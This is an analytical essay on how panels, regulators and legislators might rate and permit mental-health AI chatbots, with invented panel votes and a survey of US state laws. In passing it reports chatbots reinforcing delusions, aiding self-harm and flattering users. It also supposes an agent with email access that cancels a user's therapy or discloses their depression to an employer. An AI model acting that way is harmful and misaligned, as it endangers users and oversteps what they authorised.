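The case for professional panels is mostly practical. Their members can read the evidence, rate hundreds of scenarios and vote again when a system changes. But nobody elected them, and doctors do not learn from their training how many missed heart attacks a society should accept in return for faster advice. As long as the ratings are not compulsory, defenders of panels can reasonably answer that they are only advice, and that anyone who disagrees with the published votes can ignore them.

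Legislatures can make rules that bind people who disagree, and voters can remove the legislators. A regulator with the right powers can also order a company to hand over data, which a panel of volunteers cannot do. But legislation works in broad categories and is slow, as the EU's postponed rules on high-risk uses show. Legislators can delegate the details, as the AI Act does by letting the Commission change the list of high-risk uses. The Commission then needs its own experts, which again raises the question of who should choose them.

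Citizen panels take decisions away from both professionals and politicians. In the usual selection process, described in *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), organisers invite a random sample of the population and hold a lottery among those who agree to take part. They often balance the panel by characteristics such as gender and social class, according to *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025). Members first learn about the issue and later deliberate and vote on proposals. The Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development has documented hundreds of such assemblies. Their members have no product to sell or specialty to defend, and some will be the kind of people who bear the risk.

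But whoever writes the question and chooses the speakers can steer the answer. *From Clicks to Consensus* reports that these panels typically reach high rates of agreement. That is reassuring if members have learned from each other, but less so if they have all heard the same one-sided briefing. The paper's examples include assemblies organised with Anthropic and OpenAI, which have an interest in what the public concludes about AI. An independent organiser and a briefing that critics have checked would reduce the problem.

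People who agree to take part, including professionals, may also differ from those who decline. In the postal part of their experiment, Carpenter and colleagues accepted everyone who agreed and returned the first ratings, which was only 8.8% of the GPs and mental health professionals they had invited.

A citizen panel could not rate 2,000 detailed scenarios in a few weekends. It would do better with a handful of questions about values, such as whether people should always be able to reach a human, or how much extra risk is acceptable when the alternative is no care.

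### Rating the evidence and deciding what to allow

These bodies can do different jobs. Fitch and colleagues leave affordability to a wider group than the panel. A similar division would suit AI, but a rating from 1 to 9 does not completely separate facts from values. To judge whether benefits exceed harms by a "sufficiently wide margin", a panellist has to decide how wide the margin should be.

A more thorough separation would ask experts for estimates before anyone gives a rating. Suppose that of every 1,000 people who ask the chatbot about chest pain, four are having a heart attack and would have stayed at home if they had not asked. The chatbot reduces that number to one, but it also sends 150 people to hospital unnecessarily, or 50 for each dangerous delay it prevents. Emergency doctors and safety researchers are the right people to estimate and challenge these numbers, but they have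 no special authority on whether 50 needless trips are too many. A citizen panel could answer that question. A legislature or regulator would then decide whether companies may offer the service, on what conditions, and who pays when it goes wrong.

This arrangement would be slower than a single vote, so it would make sense mainly for uses that are common and dangerous. An ordinary panel rating would be enough for a tool that drafts a hospital's meeting minutes.

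The division can also break down after the vote. Malhotra and colleagues recount that in 2016 CMS recognised the ACR as a source of criteria for Medicare's consultation requirement. The ACR's advisory ratings thus became part of a payment rule, though Medicare never enforced it. The ACR also lobbies for the ROOT Act, which would make doctors consult ratings like the ones it writes. An organisation that rated AI uses could end up in the same position. Before giving its ratings legal force, legislators would need to set their own rules on who may sit on its panels, which interests panellists must declare and how the votes are published.

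## Can a single score capture a risk that depends on context?

Panel members have to reduce their view of an AI use to one number. This is hard for mental-health chatbots, because a conversation that helps one person could harm another. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told FDA advisers in November 2025 that many adults and teenagers use language models for psychological support, advice or companionship, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

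### Evidence of benefit and harm

At the same meeting, Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth described a chatbot called Therabot. His team first trained language models on posts from peer-support forums and transcripts of psychotherapy, but the models gave unsafe or ineffective answers. The team then trained a model on expert-written material based on cognitive behavioural therapy. In a randomised trial, its users' symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved substantially.

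Therabot was built with unusual care, so the result may not apply to general-purpose chatbots. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) also records the advisers' view that a waiting list may not be an ideal control group for such trials. People on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, and a chatbot that does better than a waiting list could still be much worse than a therapist.

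Two other speakers, the researchers Agnew and Ong, presented evidence that general-purpose models can reinforce delusions and give dangerous guidance, including help with self-harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026) attributes "tragic outcomes" to some companion chatbots that claimed to give therapeutic advice. These reports show that serious harm happens, but not how often, or how many of the people harmed would have come to harm without a chatbot.

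The FDA has not authorised any chatbot of this kind. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026) found no generative AI product for a mental-health condition among the 1,614 entries on the agency's list of AI-enabled devices in September 2026. The agency asked for comments by 19 October on how to regulate generative AI in medical devices. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that the paper behind that request is not even draft guidance.

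### What US states allow

State legislators have moved faster, and in different directions:

| State | Main rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Only a licensed professional may provide therapy, and therapists may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients | In force since August 2025 |
| Nevada | No chatbots programmed to provide mental-health care, or presented as able to | In force since July 2025 |
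| Colorado, Maine, Vermont | No AI therapy in place of a licensed professional | In force since mid-2026 |
| Rhode Island | Similar to Illinois | Enacted June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Nobody may present AI as a qualified mental-health professional | In force since July 2026 |
| Utah | Chatbots allowed if they disclose that they are AI and the company does not sell users' data | In force since May 2025 |
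| New York | Companion chatbots allowed if they detect signs of self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service | In force since November 2025 |
| California | Proposed ban on AI therapy | Vetoed September 2026 |

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) counts every state in the first five rows as banning them, although Tennessee's law only stops companies from passing AI off as a professional. The start date of Rhode Island's law is unclear. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) gives January 2027, while *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) lists the law as in force since June.

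California's legislators passed their ban by 40 votes to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly, but the governor vetoed it (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). He did sign a law that requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots and lets an injured child sue (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). In October, New York also restricted how chatbots may behave with children (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

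Nearly a third of Californians live where mental-health providers are scarce, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*. Padilla, who wrote the vetoed bill, cites the shortage to explain why people turn to chatbots. An opponent could use the same figure to argue that many chatbot users would otherwise get no help.

### Four scenarios and an invented vote

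The FDA's advisers considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. They then discussed selling it without a prescription, letting it diagnose people by itself, and offering it to people under 22. They were more comfortable using it for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression, but the FDA's summary reports no votes or ratings.

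The scenarios below adapt that discussion into something a panel could rate. The chatbot is the same in all four.

| Scenario | Supervision | In a crisis | Without the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adult, mild depression | A therapist assigns the chatbot and reads weekly reports | It alerts a clinician on call | Three-month wait for therapy |
| Unsupervised adult, mild depression | None | It shows the number of a crisis line | No treatment |
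| Unsupervised adult, severe depression | None | It shows the number of a crisis line | No treatment |
| Unsupervised 15-year-old, mild depression | None; the parents refuse therapy | It shows the number of a crisis line | No treatment |

Suppose 18 panellists rate each scenario from 1 to 9. **All these votes are invented.** The last three columns apply the ACR's measure of disagreement, which compares the spread of the middle ratings (IPR) with a threshold (IPRAS).

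| Scenario | Invented votes for 1 to 9 | Median | IPR | IPRAS threshold | Published rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adult, mild | 2, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 4, 8, 2 | 8 | 1.0 | 6.10 | 8 |
| Unsupervised adult, mild | 0, 0, 3, 3, 6, 4, 2, 0, 0 | 5 | 1.8 | 2.35 | 5 |
| Unsupervised adult, severe | 5, 6, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.0 | 6.10 | 2 |
| Unsupervised 15-year-old, mild | 4, 3, 1, 0, 2, 1, 2, 4, 1 | 5 | 5.0 | 3.10 | 5, disagreement |

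On these votes, one chatbot gets ratings from 2 to 8. A single score for the product, taken as the median of all 72 votes, would be 5, which is too low for the supervised adult and too high for the adult with severe depression.

State law can produce almost the reverse ranking. Illinois appears to forbid the supervised use, because a therapist there may not let AI hold a therapeutic conversation with a client. But *U.S. states are all over the map* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that the ban does not cover apps sold purely as self-help. A company could therefore offer the chatbot as self-help, and some people who downloaded it would have severe depression.

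### When a few panellists foresee disaster

Two of the invented panellists gave the supervised use a 1. They might share the worry of Diana Zuckerman, president of the health research group NCHR, who warned the FDA's advisers that vulnerable users may shift quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Their votes don't affect the rating. Even if the other 16 had all chosen 8, the median would still be 8. It would also be 8 however many deaths the two dissenters expected.

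The ACR's measure of disagreement can miss a large dissenting minority. If five of the 18 panellists voted 1 and the other 13 voted 8, the 30th and 70th percentiles would both be 8, so the published rating would be an unqualified 8 even though more than a quarter of the panel expected disaster. With a sixth vote of 1, the panel would count as being in disagreement and the rating would become 5. Under RAND's classic rule, four such votes would be enough to count as disagreement. Using an average instead of a median would hardly help, since two 1s and sixteen 8s average 7.2, which is still in the top band.

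Limiting the influence of a few votes makes sense, because a panellist can misread a scenario or dislike a rival's treatment. But a median gives a well-founded warning no more weight than a mistake. Someone has to ask the dissenters for their reasons to tell the two apart.

### Three ways to get a 5

The unsupervised adult with mild depression and the unsupervised 15-year-old both get a 5. Most ratings for the adult are near the middle of the scale, but for the teenager, eight panellists chose 1 to 3 and seven chose 7 to 9. Some may think any outlet is better than silence for a child whose parents refuse therapy, while others may think a chatbot should never be a depressed child's only confidant.

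A rating near the middle can also hide the fact that some panellists could not judge the case. Six panellists gave the adult a 5. Suppose all six meant that they could not judge, and the panel left out their votes. The median of the remaining 12 would still be 5, because the two middle votes would be a 4 and a 6, although none of the 12 thought the effects were balanced.

These cases need different responses. If benefits and harms are balanced, a regulator might tell users about both and leave the choice to them. If nobody knows whether the benefits outweigh the harms, a trial is worth funding. A trial might not settle a split like the one over the teenager, because panellists could agree on its results and still differ about how much risk to accept for a child. The ACR's "disagreement" label would identify the split, but its ratings would not distinguish balanced benefits and harms from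 a lack of knowledge about them.

### Why the scores cannot be averaged or multiplied

Which of two chatbots has the higher average rating can depend on the numbers assigned to each point on the scale. Suppose two panellists give one chatbot a 7 and a 9, and another chatbot two 8s. Both average 8. *First, do NOHARM* gives ratings of 7, 8 and 9 weights of 1, 8 and 24. With those weights, the chatbot with mixed ratings averages 12.5 and the other still averages 8. With weights of 1, 8 and 9, the mixed ratings would average 5. All three sets of numbers keep the ratings in the same order, so an ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer one of them.

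Multiplying scores can also rank hazards in the wrong order. A risk matrix typically gives a hazard one score for likelihood and another for severity, and some organisations multiply the two. Suppose a likelihood of up to 1% scores 1, up to 10% scores 2, and anything higher scores 3. For severity, up to 10 days of serious distress scores 1, up to 100 days scores 2, and anything longer scores 3. An 11% chance of 11 days of distress then scores 3 × 2 = 6, while a 9% chance of 99 days scores 2 × 2 = 4. The first hazard ranks higher even though it causes an average of 1.2 days of distress per user and the second causes 8.9.

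The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that risk matrices in general have this weakness. They can do worse than random choice when likelihood and severity tend to move in opposite directions. Chatbots may well fit this pattern, since bad advice is presumably common and mostly does little harm, while a suicide after bad advice is rare.

The grid in the FDA's discussion paper also has two dimensions. One is what the software does, from giving information to acting by itself, and the other is the consequence of relying on a wrong output. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency has not explained how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to its existing medical device classes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments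 on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using both dimensions but asks the agency to refine them. Neither dimension measures benefit, so the grid could help decide how rigorously to test a chatbot, but not whether anyone should use it.

### Would more scenarios solve the problem?

Defenders of the RAND/UCLA method can convincingly answer much of this by saying that the panel should split a scenario until one score fits everyone in it. Splitting clearly helps with the unsupervised adults. Without it, the panel would have to give one score to people with mild depression, who get a 5 here, and people with severe depression, who get a 2.

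The number of scenarios soon becomes a problem. Suppose a panel distinguishes four age groups, four levels of severity, three kinds of supervision, three crisis arrangements, three alternatives to the chatbot, and three medical histories (no complications, past self-harm, past psychosis). That makes 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 scenarios. A practised panellist would need six and a half to nine hours to rate them once. Rating a second chatbot would bring the total to 2,592, above the practical limit of about 2,000.

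A panel on chatbots could condense its list for practical use, as RAND's researchers did when they reduced 2,332 hysterectomy scenarios to 102. If supervised use got an 8 for every adult with mild depression, whatever the alternative, one line could cover all those scenarios. But someone condensing the list could easily drop a detail like past psychosis, which might change only a few ratings but matter a great deal in those cases.

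Splitting also leaves little evidence for each scenario. A trial with 300 users has fewer than one person for every four of the 1,296 scenarios. It would miss rare harms even without splitting. If none of the 300 came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, because the upper 95% confidence limit is then roughly 3 divided by the number of people observed. At that rate, a service with a million users would seriously harm 10,000 of them. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, researchers would need to follow about 30,000 users and find no cases.

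A chatbot may give different advice in cases that a doctor would treat as the same scenario. *First, do NOHARM* tested models on 1,000 variants of its 100 cases, changing details that physicians had confirmed should not affect the advice. Every model did worse on the variants, though clinical tools that search the medical literature declined less than general-purpose models. Two people with the same illness, history and circumstances could therefore get advice of different quality because they described themselves differently. No list of patient characteristics will fix that, so panellists would need to know how much a system's answers vary within a scenario as well as how good they are on average.

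### When users or companies misstate the context

A chatbot usually has to accept what the user types, even when a teenager claims to be 30. The FDA's advisers suggested that the device have a way to confirm a user's diagnosis.

Even a small amount of misreporting can matter. In another invented example, 100,000 people want to use a chatbot that is rated only for mild depression. Of these, 90,000 have mild depression and 10,000 have severe depression. A questionnaire screens out most of the severe cases, but 3,000 people with severe depression understate their symptoms and are admitted. Suppose that in a year 1 in 1,000 users with mild depression has a crisis, as does 1 in 20 with severe depression. There would then be 90 crises among the mild group and 150 among the severe group, who make up about 3% of users but account for more than 60% of the crises.

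A panel that rated the use for "adults with mild depression" would not have considered people outside that group who get past the sign-up questions. It would do better to rate the use for everyone who will realistically use the product, including these people. The rating would then depend partly on how good the questions are, which gives the company a reason to improve them. Asking once is not enough, because users can answer truthfully when they sign up and get worse later.

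Product labels are not much more reliable than users' answers. Gluck and Fryc, who track state bills for the Future of Privacy Forum, sort them by whether they cover chatbots, companion chatbots or mental-health chatbots, each with a distinct risk profile. But a user can ask one product for homework help, treat it as a friend and tell it about suicidal thoughts, all in the same week. Wright told the FDA's advisers about products that people use for mental health but companies market for another purpose.

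Companies can also overstate their supervision. One adviser asked how to stop them from meeting a requirement for human oversight with too few staff. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users and 1% of them trigger an alert each day. If a clinician needs 20 minutes for each of the 100 alerts, the work takes 33 hours a day. A company with one clinician on call could truthfully describe the service as supervised, but it would not be the service the panel rated 8. The scenario would have to specify how quickly a clinician responds.

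### When the model changes after the rating

Two speakers from MIT, Celi and Hilel, told the FDA's advisers that generative AI tools for mental health update constantly, so a single review is not enough. Zuckerman thought it was nearly impossible to evaluate systems that keep changing, especially for an agency with few staff. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen wanted the FDA to examine the risk of drift in a model's behaviour before authorising the model, rather than leave the problem to later monitoring.

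If a company updated its model every month, a panel that spent six months on its evidence review would be rating a version at least six updates old.

Many companies that sell a mental-health chatbot will rely on another company's model and may not control when it changes. Covington reports that the FDA has asked what contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect and respond to such updates. The agency already lets manufacturers of medical devices plan changes to their algorithms in advance. A rating could cover updates that stayed within such a plan, but a company can hardly plan for changes that its supplier has not told it about.

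Naming the model may not be enough to identify what the panel rated. On a subset of cases, *NOHARM* tested some systems both by hand, as a doctor would use them, and automatically through a programming interface. The systems scored lower when tested by hand in every comparison. The two sets of tests ran at different times, so updates could explain some of the difference, but a panel that saw only the automated results might have rated the products too highly.

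### Harm to other people and to many users at once

A chatbot that reinforces a user's delusion about a neighbour could endanger the neighbour, and a rating based only on the user's benefits and harms would not include that risk. When a patient is pregnant, an ACR panel at least knows who else is at risk. A panel rating chatbot uses would have to decide whether to count relatives, neighbours and strangers, and might have to specify in the scenario whether the user lives with children.

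Rating the risk to one user at a time also ignores whether mistakes are scattered or affect everyone at once. Suppose 1,000 people have a crisis in a given week. If each talks to a different therapist, and each therapist has a 1% chance of missing the signs, about ten people will go unnoticed, and almost certainly no more than about 20. If all 1,000 use the same chatbot, there might instead be a 1% chance each week that a faulty update disables its crisis detection. The average is still ten, but the chatbot misses nobody in most weeks and all 1,000 in a bad week. The risk to each user is 1% either way, so a panel rating individual cases could give both services the same score. A public health authority would probably worry much more about the chatbot, because a disaster on that scale could overwhelm the crisis lines that users are supposed to call.

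AI agents raise a further difficulty because they can act as well as talk. Suppose a company gives its chatbot access to users' email and calendars so it can book appointments. It might cancel a therapy session because the user said therapy was pointless, or email the user's employer about depression the user had kept private. The panel rated a conversation and did not consider either action. The FDA's paper acknowledges that agents may raise unique risks but does not propose separate rules for them. A usable scenario would list the tools the system can use and the actions that need the user's approval, and the rating would lapse if the company added a tool.

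### Is safety a property of the model?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, that nobody can judge how safe a model is without knowing how people will use it. For example, a model can write a persuasive email without any information about whether the sender will attach a brochure or a virus. In the invented votes above, the same chatbot gets an 8 or a 2 depending on who uses it and who monitors that use. The FDA has taken a similar position that medical device manufacturers must evaluate the finished device and not only the model inside it.

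Context does not account for all of the risk, because models differ even when the context stays the same. *NOHARM* tested systems on identical cases and found that following the worst one's advice would have risked severe harm more than eight times as often as following the best one's. Jacobson's team got unsafe answers after training on one set of data and good trial results after training on another. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the FDA's advisers that language models tend to agree with users at the expense of accuracy and to express confidence in wrong answers. A chatbot built on a model with those faults will probably inherit them unless its developers correct or contain them.

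The model itself also matters because the safeguards around it may fail. A patient who gets bad advice with no clinician present has nobody else to catch it. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's paper suggests stricter controls for functions that patients use directly, because patients may not recognise errors.

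A sensible compromise would be to test the model once and rate its uses separately. The FDA is considering a similar arrangement, in which model developers could voluntarily file information about a model with the agency, and device manufacturers could refer to it with the developer's permission. If a model did poorly on its test, for example by often agreeing with delusions, raters could rule out every unsupervised use in mental health. They would still need to consider the users and safeguards of each use before approving it, even if the model did well.

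### Possible repairs

Panellists could separately estimate benefit, harm and their own confidence before giving an overall rating. For the unsupervised adult with mild depression, they might estimate that for every 1,000 users, 60 more would recover than otherwise would, with a plausible range of 20 to 100, and one would come to serious harm, with a range of 0 to 10. (These figures are invented too.) Readers could then see that the panel expects some benefit and is very unsure about harm, which they could not tell from a rating of 5. Unlike ordinal scores, numbers of people can also be added and compared. However, this method would mean more work for panellists and risk false precision, since a panel with little evidence would be guessing at both numbers.

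**Vetoes for irreversible harm.** A panel could block a high rating if enough members predicted deaths or other irreversible harm, but it is hard to decide how many should be enough. Suppose each of 18 panellists independently has a 5% chance of raising a mistaken veto. If one veto were enough, the panel would wrongly block 60% of safe uses. Requiring two would cut that to 23%, and requiring three to 6%. But if three were required, the two panellists who foresaw disaster for the supervised adult could not block a high rating, even if they were right.

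A veto also tends to favour doing nothing, because panellists would use it against harm from the chatbot but not against harm from its absence, even though suicide is just as irreversible when the person had no chatbot. A milder rule seems better. If even one panellist predicted irreversible harm, the panel would have to discuss how it could happen, vote again and publish the objection beside the rating. Dissenters could then change minds or leave a warning, but could not block a useful service on their own.

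Each rating could expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year, or as soon as the model changed. If every minor update cancelled the rating, hardly any rating would last, so the panel would need a quick way to tell which updates matter. Hilel described testing models in a laboratory with simulated users, which avoids using real patients' data. Suppose a chatbot recognised 95% of 1,000 simulated crises when the panel rated it. Chance alone would rarely move a repeat test on new cases by more than about two percentage points. If an update lowered the figure to 90%, the rating could be suspended until the panel met. Companies would have to give outsiders access for such tests, as Celi and Hilel urged the FDA to require. The testers would also need to keep the cases secret so that nobody could train a model to pass.

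The easiest fix is to publish the vote counts, as the ACR does. Readers would then see that the supervised adult's 8 included two votes of 1 and that the teenager's 5 came from a split panel. The FDA's summary of its advisers' discussion, which gives no such counts, records that the committee "expressed greater concern" about moderate to severe depression, but not whether every member or only a few shared that view.

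Vote counts would still not show why panellists voted as they did, so those who gave extreme ratings could each add an anonymous sentence of explanation. Many patients would never read these explanations, and software that filtered chatbots by score would not use them. They would also have no effect under a law that permitted any use rated 7 or more, unless its drafters specified what should happen when two of 18 panellists expected people to die.
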